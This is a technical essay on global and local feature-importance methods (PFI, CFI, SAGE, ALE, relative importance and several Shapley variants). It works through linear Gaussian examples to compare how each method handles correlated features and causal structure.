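We can check the marginal SAGE value of X₂ by hand. X₁ adds nothing to any subset, so only the order of X₂ and X₃ matters. If X₂ comes before X₃, it adds 1.5. If it comes after, it raises the value from 2.25 to 2.75, adding 0.5. The average of the two contributions is 1.

All the scores are in units of squared error, but their sizes are not comparable from row to row. CFI and refitting agree on X₃ only by coincidence. For the best predictor, which is x₃ alone, CFI would be 2 and refitting would still give 1, because randomly replacing X₃ adds noise to the prediction, while a refitted model omits the feature.

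### Crediting an unused feature and missing a used one

Conditional SAGE and CFI can both mislead an analyst who wants to know which features f uses. Conditional SAGE assigns importance to X₁, which f does not use, so an analyst who relied on it would look for a dependence that does not exist. CFI assigns no importance to X₂, which accounts for half of the model's weight, so an analyst who relied on it would miss that f depends on X₂.

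Conditional Shapley values keep inputs realistic but credit unused features. With the correct sampler, CFI also evaluates the model only on plausible combinations, but it never credits a feature that f does not use. It still does not measure how f responds to X₂. "Extrapolation-free" and "not model-faithful" are therefore different properties, and a method can fail to be faithful without crediting an unused feature.

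CFI and conditional SAGE treat X₁ differently because they handle the other features differently. X₁ gets its conditional SAGE value because it helps predict X₂ and X₃ when they are unknown. CFI keeps X₂ and X₃ at their real values, so X₁ could matter only through the input x₁, which has no effect on the model's prediction.

König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, sort the measures into two groups. PFI and marginal SAGE measure "direct importance", which comes only through the feature's own input. Conditional SAGE and CFI measure "associative importance", which depends on the information a feature adds to what is already known. This grouping correctly describes how the methods handle correlations, but it puts CFI and conditional SAGE together even though they give opposite results for X₁. Knowing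 that a score is associative is therefore not enough to predict which error it will contain.

### PFI can miss a used feature too

PFI and marginal SAGE give the right zeros and non-zeros for f, but PFI would fail for the slightly different model x₃ + 0.5·x₂, which adds a useless term to the best predictor. This model's error is U_Y − 0.5·X₂, with a mean square of 1.5. Shuffling X₂ replaces the useless term with another that has the same mean square, so the mean squared error stays at 1.5. The PFI of X₂ is therefore 0, although shuffling it changes the predictions by a mean square of 1.

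Molnar and colleagues found the same thing in a model that had learned only noise. They trained boosted decision trees on 20 independent features to predict a target unrelated to any of them. PFI on test data was close to zero for every feature, since none of them helped predict the target. The average size of the marginal SHAP values, which do not involve the target, was clearly above zero for the features the trees used. They advise measuring effects on the loss only if the question is how well the model generalizes, and effects on the prediction if the question is which features it relies on.

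PFI still satisfies sensitivity, because a feature the model doesn't use always gets a score of zero. The converse is not guaranteed for any score based on loss, because a feature can also score zero when the model uses it but that use neither helps nor hurts performance.

The PFI formula also allows negative scores. Suppose the target is unrelated to two positively correlated features and the model adds them. The bracket for each feature is then minus their covariance, so shuffling either one makes the model more accurate. If the model subtracts one from the other instead, both scores are positive. Ewald and colleagues give the extreme case, where the two features are identical and the model is x₁ − x₂. On real rows this model always predicts 0, the best possible prediction, yet each feature has a PFI of 2.

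### When a zero for a used feature is the right answer

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes a "minimal axiom" under which a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the target once all the others are known. By this standard, CFI and refitting are right to give X₂ zero importance, and PFI is wrong to give it 1.

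Conditional SAGE also fails the axiom. In an illustration by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, two Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.6 and the target is a multiple of the first. If the model is correct, the second feature still gets 18% of the credit, for the same reason as the unused feature in Gnasso's simulation. They worry that scientists would mistake this credit for a discovery. Sarpong and Commey also warn against using a global Shapley score to select features, because Shapley's conditions do not ensure that the highest-scoring features form a good subset.

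The axiom concerns the distribution of the features and the target, while sensitivity concerns the fitted function. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that if the target is a function of the features plus independent noise, a feature adds nothing given the others exactly when the best predictor does not depend on it. The axiom and sensitivity therefore give zero importance to the same features when the model is the best predictor. For the predictor x₃ in the chain, PFI is (0, 0, 6) and CFI is (0, 0, 2), so both are nonzero only for X₃. The alteration to the model is the only reason PFI and CFI disagree about X₂.

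Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect training to filter out redundant features in practice, and they report supporting experiments with several kinds of model. Strong correlation can prevent this, however. Blesch and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on the same simulated data. Three redundant features had coefficients near zero in the linear model, but all three were important to the forest as measured by PFI. They describe this as importance "leaking" to correlated features. But PFI is zero for any feature the model ignores, so the forest must have split on all three.

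### A second graph with two models

Ewald and colleagues compared more of these measures on a graph with five features. X₁, X₃ and X₅ are independent standard normal variables, X₂ is almost an exact copy of X₁, and X₄ is X₃ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target is X₄ + X₅ + X₄·X₅ plus a little noise, so it does not depend on X₁ or X₂. They simulated 10,000 rows and trained a random forest and a linear model with pairwise products of features on 70% of them. Both models explained more than 99% of the target's variance on the remaining rows.

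The linear model nevertheless contained the term 0.36·x₁ − 0.36·x₂. In real rows the two parts nearly cancel, because X₁ and X₂ are nearly equal. Shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, so PFI, a marginal method, gave both features positive scores. The marginal SAGE value function gave both negative scores. When only X₁ is known, the term becomes 0.36·x₁ plus a constant, which adds about 0.13 to the squared error and contains no information about the target.

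CFI and refitting singled out X₅. Ewald and colleagues consider this correct because X₄ is so similar to X₃, and they treat X₅ as the only feature that adds information once all the others are known. But X₄ also adds a little, because the target depends on X₄ itself, including the noise that X₃ lacks. The true function depends on X₄ and X₅ in exactly the same way, and its PFI is about 4 for both, but its exact CFI is 0.04 for X₄ and 4.02 for X₅.

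### Relative feature importance

PFI preserves none of a feature's relationships with the other features, while CFI preserves all of them. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) introduces RFI, a measure that lets the analyst choose which relationships to preserve. RFI replaces the feature's values with draws from its distribution given a chosen set G of variables. Given G, the draws are independent of the remaining features and the target. RFI equals PFI when G is empty and CFI when G contains all the other features.

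For a linear model and squared error, the formula for PFI carries over, with every covariance taken given G:

RFIⱼ = 2βⱼ E[Cov(Y, Xⱼ | X_G) − Σ βₖ Cov(Xₖ, Xⱼ | X_G)]

In the chain, when we condition on X₁, X₂ varies only through its noise term. This noise has variance 1 and passes in full to X₃ and Y, so X₃ and Y each have covariance 1 with X₂, and the score for X₂ is 2·0.5·(1 − 0.5·1) = 0.5. When we condition on X₃ instead, X₂ is unrelated to Y and the score is 0. The following table also shows how often the replacement for X₂ differs from X₃ by more than 3.

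| Conditioning set | Score of X₂ | More than 3 away from X₃ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18% |
| X₁ | 0.5 | 8% |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.3% |

Conditioning on X₁ therefore avoids some of the extrapolation and still detects that f uses X₂. Conditioning on X₃ makes the pairs of X₂ and X₃ as realistic as the original ones, but the score no longer detects that f uses X₂.

König, Molnar and colleagues prove that RFI is always zero for a feature the model does not use, so X₁ scores zero for every conditioning set. Conditioning on such a feature can still reveal its indirect role by changing the other features' scores. Here, conditioning on X₁ lowers the score of X₂ from 1 to 0.5 and that of X₃ from 2 to 1.5. They also prove that adding a variable to the conditioning set can change a feature's score only if the two are dependent given the variables already in the set. In the chain, the score of X₃ is 1 given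 X₂ and remains 1 if we add X₁, because X₁ is related to X₃ only through X₂.

They suggest using this to audit a model that leaves out a protected attribute such as sex but can partly reconstruct it from other features. In one of their simulations, X₁ stands for the protected attribute and affects the target through two paths, one through X₂ and X₃ and the other through X₄. A linear model fitted to the data used only X₃ and X₄. Conditioning on X₁ lowered the scores of both, which exposed X₁'s indirect influence. Suppose the auditor considers X₂ a legitimate reason for a decision. Adding X₁ to a conditioning set that already contained X₂ left the score of X₃ unchanged but lowered the score of X₄ further, so the legitimate reason did not cover the influence through X₄.

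The conditioning set can include variables that were unavailable during training. In another simulation, a hidden variable C affects the target and two of the model's three features. The model gives X₃ a coefficient of 0.67 only because X₃ is a proxy for C. Relative to C, the score of X₃ falls to zero, while that of X₁ does not change. The score of X₂ falls but stays positive because X₂ also affects the target directly. Neither PFI nor CFI could distinguish these cases. X₃ is another example of a feature that the model uses but that gets no credit, though here this results from the analyst's deliberate choice of C.

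Blesch and colleagues computed relative scores for a random forest that predicts hourly bike rentals. Temperature became much less important when they conditioned on the season, and less important still when they added the hour, as expected, since both help predict the temperature. The hour, however, became more important when they conditioned only on whether it was a workday. They suggest that the two features interact because people ride at different times on workdays and holidays. But an interaction in the model cannot change the score if the features are independent, and these are, since workdays and holidays have the same 24 hours. The increase more likely comes from the adversarial random forest that generated the replacement values.

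## Whether one method can be true to both

Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are always equal and have a mean of zero. The functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 then make the same prediction for everybody, although the first ignores x₂, the second ignores x₁ and the third uses both. This is a problem for any method that aims to be true to both the model and the data. Consider three requirements for such a method:

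1. The scores depend only on the distribution of the features and on the function's output for inputs that occur in it.
2. An input that the function ignores gets zero.
3. If the predictions vary, at least one input gets a nonzero score.

No method can meet all three requirements. The first requires the functions x₁ and x₂ to get the same scores. The second requires X₂ to get zero for the function x₁, and X₁ to get zero for the function x₂. Since the scores are the same, both features get zero for both functions, which violates the third requirement.

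Each of the main methods fails to meet a different requirement. The scores of X₁ and X₂ below are for an individual with x₁ = x₂ = 1, except for CFI, which is a score for the whole population.

| Function | Marginal Shapley | Conditional Shapley | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Marginal Shapley values distinguish the functions by evaluating them on inputs that never occur. In the first two rows, conditional Shapley values give credit to an input that the function ignores. CFI draws a new value for each feature given the other, but this value always equals the old one, so the loss never changes.

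Raskutti and colleagues use the same functions to separate two meanings of irrelevance. If the target is the common value of X₁ and X₂, neither feature adds information once the other is known, whichever function we use to predict the target. But the function (x₁ + x₂)/2 depends on both features, since its output rises from 0 to 1 when the input changes from (0, 0) to (2, 0), although no real individual has the second input.

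### When the correlation is high but not perfect

The argument needs two different functions that agree on every realistic input. If X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.99, every combination of values has a positive density, so no two different continuous functions agree on all realistic inputs. The first requirement then no longer forces x₁ and x₂ to have the same scores, and a method can meet all three requirements. In the chain example, a least-squares regression of f's predictions on the three features, using only real rows, recovers the coefficients 0, 0.5 and 0.5 exactly.

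Raskutti and colleagues prove a related result for targets that are an exact, sufficiently smooth function of the features. If each feature still varies once the others are known, a condition they call non-redundancy, then the function does not depend on a feature exactly when that feature adds no information about the target given the others. Non-redundancy fails when X₁ always equals X₂.

High correlation still makes the scores unstable. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, studied how much explanations can change when a model's predictions change only slightly. In one of their examples, X₁ and X₂ are both equal to a standard normal variable plus a little independent noise, and X₃ is independent of them. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation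 of 0.99, and the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃ differ by only 0.14 in root mean square over the data. But switching from the first model to the second doubles the marginal Shapley value of X₁ and reduces that of X₂ to zero, so each changes by about 1 in root mean square. The conditional values of X₁ and X₂ change by only about 0.07 each.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that this holds in general for conditional Shapley values. Over the data, the explanations of two models never differ by more than the models' predictions do. Marginal values have no such limit. For example, if the model is 10·(x₁ − x₂) and the standard deviation of the noise is reduced to 0.01, the predictions have a variance of only 0.02, but the marginal values of X₁ and X₂ each have a variance of about 100 and almost cancel when added.

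This instability is not specific to Shapley values. Any method that reports the coefficients 1 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 0 for the second gives sharply different scores to models with nearly the same predictions. When features are almost copies of each other, scores that are faithful to the model depend on details that the training data hardly determine. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that this could be a problem for organizations that retrain their models regularly. A lender's stated reasons for rejecting applicants could change while its decisions stay nearly the same.

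### Which inputs count as part of the model

The second requirement assumes that there is a fact about which features a function ignores. This is true if "the model" means the function on all possible inputs. The functions x₁ and x₂ are then different models, and a method restricted to realistic inputs lacks the information to distinguish them. But if "the model" means the function only on realistic inputs, x₁ and x₂ are the same model. There is then no fact about which feature it ignores, because it can be written using either feature alone, though it needs one of them. On this reading, splitting the credit equally is not a mistake.

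The book chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* illustrates the case for the narrower meaning. Its example model predicts x₁ + x₂, except that it always predicts 2 if x₁ is above 0.7 and x₂ is below 0.3, a region with no data. The exception causes steep jumps in the partial dependence plots, although it affects no real predictions. The chapter argues that such oddities usually should not affect the interpretation of a model.

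However, a model may later receive inputs that were absent from its training data. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studies decision policies that behave identically in their original environment but have different feature attributions. (The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many models that fit the same data equally well.) When the environment changed, the policies behaved differently. The different attributions therefore reflected a real difference between the policies that was not visible in their original behavior.

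The chapter recommends including unfamiliar regions only deliberately, by simulating the data one expects the model to receive. This makes the assumption explicit, which is better than averaging over whatever combinations a shuffle produces. Simulation doesn't help if nobody can predict how the inputs will change.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots relax the first requirement only a little. They change a feature's value by a small amount instead of replacing it with any value in its range. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced the following procedure:

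1. Divide the range of feature j into intervals that contain about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, predict once with feature j at the upper end of the interval and once with it at the lower end, keeping the other features at their real values. Take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the resulting curve so that its mean is zero.

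As the intervals shrink, the slope of the curve at z approaches E[∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z], the model's average sensitivity to feature j among individuals whose value is z. In the chain, the partial derivatives of f are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 everywhere, so the ALE plots are straight lines with these slopes. Averaging the predictions over the same individuals gave slopes of 1, 1 and 5/6, because that average also included the contributions of correlated features. ALE subtracts two predictions for the same individual, so these contributions cancel.

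If the model is a sum of functions of single features, ALE recovers each function up to a constant, however correlated the features are. So do partial dependence plots, but they rely on the model being right in regions without data. Apley compared the two on 200 points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁, with the target x₁ + x₂². For a regression tree with 100 leaves, the ALE plots were close to the true line and parabola, while the partial dependence plots were far off. Apley then trained a neural network on each of 50 new samples with some noise in the target. The ALE plots were accurate every time, and the partial dependence plots often were not. ALE also takes less computation, since it needs two predictions per row instead of one for each point on the plot.

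The impossibility argument also applies to ALE. If X₁ always equals X₂, ALE gives slopes of 1 and 0 for the function x₁ and slopes of 0 and 1 for the function x₂. It can distinguish the two functions because even a small change to one feature moves the point off the line x₁ = x₂, so it still extrapolates, though never far from real data. For linear models it returns the coefficients, so it is as unstable as marginal Shapley values when features are nearly identical.

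Borgonovo and colleagues propose two indices that turn these small differences into an importance score. One adds up the squared differences, so it depends on the width of the intervals. For a linear model, halving the width divides the score by four. The other index avoids this by dividing each difference by the width.

### The dispute about interactions

If the chain's model were x₂·x₃, its sensitivity to x₂ would be x₃, which averages x₂ among individuals with X₂ = x₂. The ALE plot for x₂ would then be the parabola x₂²/2 − 1, and the plot for x₃ would be x₃²/3 − 1. If the two features were independent, both plots would be flat. The curves therefore depend on the correlation between the features as well as on the model.

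Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers this a serious flaw. In Grömping's example, the model is 200 + x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.1·x₁·x₂, and the features are normal with means of 10 and 50 and standard deviations of 2 and 5. The partial dependence plot for x₂ has a slope of 0.5 at any correlation between the features. With a correlation of 0.9, the slope of the ALE plot rises from 0.14 at x₂ = 40 to 0.86 at x₂ = 60. With a correlation of −0.9, the slope for the same model falls from 0.86 to 0.14 over that range.

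Apley knew about this behavior and defended it, arguing that when two correlated features interact strongly, it is unclear what the effect of either one alone should mean, and that one should also look at the interaction. For a product of two positively correlated features, increasing either feature tends to raise the output when that feature is high and lower it when that feature is low, as in a parabola. Grömping replies that the same defense would excuse plots of the conditional expectation, which both of them reject, and concludes that partial dependence is the only conceptually convincing option of the three.

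But Grömping's own simulations show why people use ALE anyway. Grömping trained a random forest on 2,000 rows simulated from this model with a correlation of −0.9, using only one randomly chosen feature as the candidate for each split. The partial dependence plot for x₂ was almost flat, while the ALE plot rose at roughly the right rate in the middle of the range. Partial dependence has the better definition for a known function with interactions, but ALE can come closer to the truth when the function is a fitted model that extrapolates badly.

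I think it is safest to read an ALE plot one segment at a time. Each segment correctly averages the model's sensitivity over realistic individuals. But different segments average over different people, so the curve they add up to may not describe any individual.

### Shuffling within subgroups

Molnar, König and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features*, look for subgroups of individuals within which a feature is independent of the others. They train a decision tree to predict the feature from the other features, with at least 30 rows in each leaf, and treat each leaf as a subgroup. They then shuffle the feature separately within each subgroup and measure the rise in loss. The average rise across all subgroups estimates CFI. One can also draw a separate partial dependence plot for each subgroup.

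This works perfectly if the dependence comes from a few groups. In one of their examples, X₁ follows one normal distribution if X₂ is below 0.5 and another, with a higher mean and a wider spread, otherwise. Splitting at 0.5 makes the two features independent within each group. Shuffling within a group then creates only realistic rows, so marginal and conditional methods agree there. The groups can also be informative in themselves. When Molnar and colleagues explained a model of bike rentals, temperature was highly predictive in winter but not in summer.

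The method fits a linear Gaussian SCM badly. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of groups can remove a linear Gaussian dependence. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) also lists separable groups as an assumption researchers have to make, although it credits the method with reducing extrapolation.

In the chain, the best first split for predicting X₂ is at X₃ = 0. Within each half, the correlation between X₂ and X₃ is still 0.65, down from 0.82 overall. If we shuffle X₂ within the two halves, its score is 0.36, compared with a PFI of 1 and a CFI of 0. More splits bring the shuffled rows closer to the real distribution, but they also bring the score closer to zero, even though f uses X₂. The size of the tree therefore determines where the score falls between PFI and CFI, as the leaf size does for adversarial random forests.

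### Direct and associative parts

Another approach is to report two kinds of importance and show how they are connected. König and colleagues give the example of a model that uses zip code and job experience but not ethnicity, which is associated with zip code. PFI gives ethnicity no importance and conditional SAGE gives it some, but neither shows that information about ethnicity enters the model through zip code.

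Their framework, DEDACT, adds two quantities. "AI via" measures how much of a variable's associative importance passes through a chosen model input. "DI from" measures how much of an input's direct importance comes from information in a chosen variable. To compute either, one uses the variable to predict only the chosen input and leaves the other inputs uninformative.

We can apply this to X₁ in the chain, using expected predictions as SAGE does. Knowing X₁ alone reduces the squared error by 1. If we use x₁ to update only the input x₂, the expected prediction is 0.5·x₁ and the error falls by 0.75. Updating only x₃ also reduces it by 0.75. These reductions overlap, and averaging over both orders gives each path 0.5. X₁ therefore has no direct importance, and its associative importance passes equally through X₂ and X₃. The direct importance of X₂ alone is 1.5, twice the 0.75 gained by updating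 x₂ from x₁, so information in X₁ accounts for half of what the model gains from X₂.

König and colleagues prove that an input with nonzero direct importance must affect the model's output. Nonzero associative importance shows that the variable is informative about the target, but for SAGE this guarantee requires the model to be the best predictor under squared error or a similar loss. DEDACT requires samples from conditional distributions, though not a causal graph. It also leaves some inputs unrealistic. When we update x₂ to match x₁ but not x₃, a nonlinear model has to predict for mismatched values of X₂ and X₃.

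### Restricting Shapley values to valid inputs

One can also keep the marginal expectation but exclude impossible inputs. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, do this for tables built from relational databases, where some columns determine others exactly. In their example, a 35-year-old applicant is refused a loan. The table contains both age and life stage, and age determines life stage. Kernel SHAP, a common way to estimate marginal Shapley values, creates an impossible input by combining the applicant's age with the life stage "older" from another row.

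RelShap collects such rules from the database, the query that built the table, and the data. Whenever a coalition contains age, RelShap adds the correct life stage before filling in the remaining features from other rows. For the rejected applicant, this reduces the score of life stage from 0.23 to zero and makes age the most important feature. Coalitions that become identical need only one evaluation, which saves time without changing the scores.

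The model uses life stage for at least some combinations of inputs, because the feature's original score is nonzero, and an exactly computed marginal value is nonzero only if the function depends on the feature. Lee and colleagues nevertheless call that score an artifact, and RelShap gives life stage a score of zero. RelShap can also give credit to a feature the model does not use. If a model used only life stage, and age were the only other feature in the table, RelShap would give age half of the credit, because knowing age would already determine the prediction.

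Lee and colleagues report that RelShap found the dominant feature in controlled tests where Kernel SHAP and conditional SHAP did not. They describe this as more faithful to the data-generating process, which is a different aim from reporting what the function uses. When an optional mode traces rows back to the original database, knowing that an applicant is 35 also determines the applicant's employment status and total transactions, because only one applicant is that age. This resembles the problem that Sundararajan and Najmi found with unique values, where any feature that identifies a row can get credit for everything in it.

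Exact rules do not cover ordinary correlation. The chain has no such rules, so RelShap would return the marginal values 0, 1 and 1.5 for the individual (1, 2, 3). ManifoldShap, an earlier method that Lee and colleagues describe, restricts inputs to an estimated region where data occur. Suppose we apply this to the chain by letting X₂ and X₃ differ by at most 3. If we know only that X₃ = 3, X₂ must lie between 0 and 6, and its average in that range is about 1.13. The expected prediction is then 2.06, between the marginal value of 1.5 and the conditional value of 2.5. A similar limit on the difference between X₁ and X₂ would give X₁ some credit, which would violate sensitivity.

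### Groups and independent factors

The conflict disappears if the features or groups being scored are independent. Miroshnikov and colleagues propose grouping features by how strongly they depend on one another and treating each group as one player. If the groups are independent, their marginal and conditional Shapley values are equal and are stable when the model's predictions change slightly. When X₁ and X₂ are always equal, the pair gets all the credit under any of the three functions. But a group's score doesn't show which of its features the model uses. In the chain, all three features depend on one another, so the only valid group contains all three, and its score is the prediction minus the average prediction.

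Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors, though they leave this to future work. In the chain, the noise terms are such factors:

f = 0.5·(U₁ + U₂) + 0.5·(U₁ + U₂ + U₃) = U₁ + U₂ + 0.5·U₃

For the individual (1, 2, 3), all three noise terms equal 1. Their marginal and conditional Shapley values are both 1, 1 and 0.5, and neither calculation combines values that could not occur together. U₁ scores 1 even though f ignores x₁, because U₁ also reaches the model through x₂ and x₃.

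However, the factors are not unique. In the reversed chain, they are X₃ and the noise terms V₂ = X₂ − (2/3)X₃ and V₁ = X₁ − X₂/2. The same model is then (5/6)·X₃ + 0.5·V₂. For the same individual, V₁ and V₂ are both zero, so X₃ gets the entire 2.5. The explanation changes even though the model, the individual and the joint distribution of the features stay the same. Choosing between the two sets of factors requires knowing the direction of the arrows.

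## What the causal structure of the world adds

The direction of the arrows also matters to anyone who wants to act on an explanation. A doctor who asks whether lowering a patient's BMI would prolong their life is asking how an intervention on BMI would affect the target Y. Neither model-faithful scores nor conditional ones measure this, even when the model predicts Y very well.

### A model that relies on consequences

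Molnar and colleagues show this with a second linear Gaussian SCM, in which all coefficients and variances are 1. A linear model fitted to their data has the coefficients 0.329, 0.323, −0.327, 0.342 and 0.334 for x₁ to x₅, and explains 94.3% of the variance of Y (R² = 0.943). All five features look about equally relevant, although X₃, X₄ and X₅ do not cause Y.

The following equations reproduce these numbers. They are a reconstruction from the coefficients, and other graphs would fit too.

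- X₁ = U₁
- X₂ = X₁ + U₂
- X₃ = U₃
- Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y
- X₄ = Y + X₃ + U₄
- X₅ = Y + U₅

The features provide three pieces of evidence about Y. Its causes suggest the value x₁ + x₂. X₅ is Y plus noise, and so is X₄ − X₃. Each of the three is off by an independent noise term of variance 1, so the best predictor is their average:

(1/3)·[(x₁ + x₂) + (x₄ − x₃) + x₅]

This gives coefficients of 1/3, 1/3, −1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The average of three such errors has variance 1/3. Because Y = 2U₁ + U₂ + U_Y has variance 6, R² is 1 − (1/3)/6 = 17/18, or about 0.944. Without the arrow from X₁ to X₂, R² would be 8/9.

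The table compares four meanings of "one more unit" of each feature.

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction if only the input changes | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Change in expected prediction if we observe the higher value | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Change in expected prediction if we intervene in the world | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Change in expected Y if we intervene in the world | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

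The top row, which is true to the model, understates the effect of X₁ on Y by a factor of six and gives weight to three features that have no effect. The second row, which is true to the data, exaggerates the effect of X₂ because X₁ causes both X₂ and Y. It also makes X₄ and X₅ look important, although they are consequences of Y.

The third row differs from the fourth even though it uses the causal graph. Raising X₅ changes the prediction but not Y, because the model uses X₅ as evidence about Y. In the same way, a drug that suppressed a symptom without treating the disease would lower a patient's predicted risk.

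### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

The numbers in the top row are also the slopes of the partial dependence plots. According to Zhao and Hastie, reading such a slope as a causal effect on Y requires the other features to meet the back-door condition. None of them can be an effect of the feature in question, and together they must block every path to Y that starts with an arrow into that feature. Molnar and colleagues add that the model must perform well.

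None of the five features meets the condition. X₂ is an effect of X₁, and X₄ is an effect of both X₂ and X₃. The arrows into X₄ and X₅ come directly from Y, so no other feature can block them.

Leaving out X₃, X₄ and X₅ helps, because the best predictor is then x₁ + x₂, whose slope for x₂ is 1, the correct effect. The slope for x₁ is also 1, but this covers only the part of X₁'s effect that doesn't go through X₂. To get the full effect of 2, we would have to leave out X₂ as well. No single accurate model gives the full effects of both features as partial dependence slopes.

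The chain example shows why the model's accuracy matters. X₁ and X₂ meet the back-door condition for X₃, but the slope for x₃ is half of X₃'s effect on Y because the altered model gives X₃ too little weight.

A less ambitious goal is to find out which features are direct causes of Y, without measuring their effects. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove that changing one input at a time reveals this under four assumptions:

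- The inputs include no effects of Y.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- The model matches the true conditional probabilities.
- The data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies.

The average prediction then changes with a feature exactly when that feature is a direct cause of Y. The five-feature model breaks the first assumption by including X₄ and X₅. X₃ is not an effect of Y, but it gets weight because it makes X₄ more informative about Y. If we drop X₄, the coefficient of X₃ becomes zero.

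Cheng and colleagues point out that this takes much less causal knowledge than a full graph. With m features, an analyst has to decide whether each feature comes before or after Y, which takes m decisions, while ordering all the features takes about m²/2. Hidden variables weaken the result, because a feature that is only an effect of a hidden cause of Y also changes the prediction and can look like a direct cause.

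### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues use the graph to explain the prediction f(x) rather than Y. Their causal Shapley values are based on the causal expectation and take into account that one feature can affect the prediction through others.

In the chain example, intervening on one feature at a time changes the expected prediction by 1, 1 and 0.5 per unit of X₁, X₂ and X₃. These are the slopes of what *Causal Dependence Plots* calls total dependence plots. The conditional slopes were 1, 1 and 5/6. Only X₃ differs, because conditioning on it also changes the expected value of X₂, which adds 0.5·(2/3) = 1/3 to the slope. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) give an everyday example in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*: people with a degree may differ in age from people without one, but giving someone a degree does not change their age.

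For the individual (1, 2, 3), only two coalitions have different values than under the conditional expectation. If we set only X₃ to 3, X₂ keeps its average of 0 and the expected prediction is 1.5 instead of 2.5. If we set X₁ to 1 and X₃ to 3, X₂ has an average of 1 and the expected prediction is 2 instead of 2.5. The Shapley formula gives

- φ₁ = (1/3)(1 − 0) + (1/6)(2 − 2) + (1/6)(2 − 1.5) + (1/3)(2.5 − 2.5) = 5/12
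- φ₂ = (1/3)(2 − 0) + (1/6)(2 − 1) + (1/6)(2.5 − 1.5) + (1/3)(2.5 − 2) = 7/6
- φ₃ = (1/3)(1.5 − 0) + (1/6)(2 − 1) + (1/6)(2.5 − 2) + (1/3)(2.5 − 2) = 11/12

which again add up to 2.5. In the reversed chain, where X₃ comes first, the same individual gets 0, 1/2 and 2. Unlike marginal and conditional Shapley values, causal ones therefore distinguish the two chains.

Heskes and colleagues also split each value into two parts. The direct part comes from replacing a feature's own input, and the indirect part comes from the change this causes in features that are still unknown. In the chain, X₁'s credit is all indirect because f ignores X₁, while X₃'s is all direct. X₂ gets 3/4 directly and 5/12 through X₃. Reporting both parts therefore does not hide which features the model uses.

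Their main example is a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals for each day. Marginal Shapley values explain both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values attribute the predictions to the season as well as the temperature, so the explanations for the two days differ.

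Heskes and colleagues call the marginal explanation counterintuitive, citing psychological research on how people compare events with what is normal. But they did not test this on users, and the marginal explanation correctly describes what the model responds to.

### Putting causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, also explain the prediction but keep the conditional expectation. They average the Shapley value only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the condition that features contributing equally to every coalition get equal credit. If one feature fully determines another, for example, an analyst may want to credit only the cause.

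In the chain, only the order X₁, X₂, X₃ remains. The expected prediction rises from 0 to 1, then to 2 and finally to 2.5, so the features get 1, 1 and 0.5. Each feature gets credit only for what its causes do not already explain. The noise terms U₁, U₂ and U₃ received the same values when we rewrote the model in terms of independent factors.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, without ordering the features within either group. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Knowing someone's sex helps predict features such as marital status, occupation and working hours, and the ordering credits sex for this.

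Heskes and colleagues object to the method on two grounds. First, if two features are correlated only because of a hidden common cause, the method gives credit to one that the model ignores, although intervening on that feature would not affect the prediction. Second, the values can change abruptly when the analyst adds an arrow for an effect that does not exist. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the output is 1, each feature normally gets a credit of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, their credits become 0 and 1/2, even though the data have not changed. Causal Shapley values remain at 1/4 each.

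### Explaining the outcome itself

Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the prediction in the causal expectation with the real target Y. Parafita and colleagues prove that any feature that is not a direct or indirect cause of Y gets zero, so X₃, X₄ and X₅ get zero in the five-feature example. X₁ gets 1.5·x₁ and X₂ gets x₂ − 0.5·x₁. These add up to x₁ + x₂, the expected value of Y given its causes.

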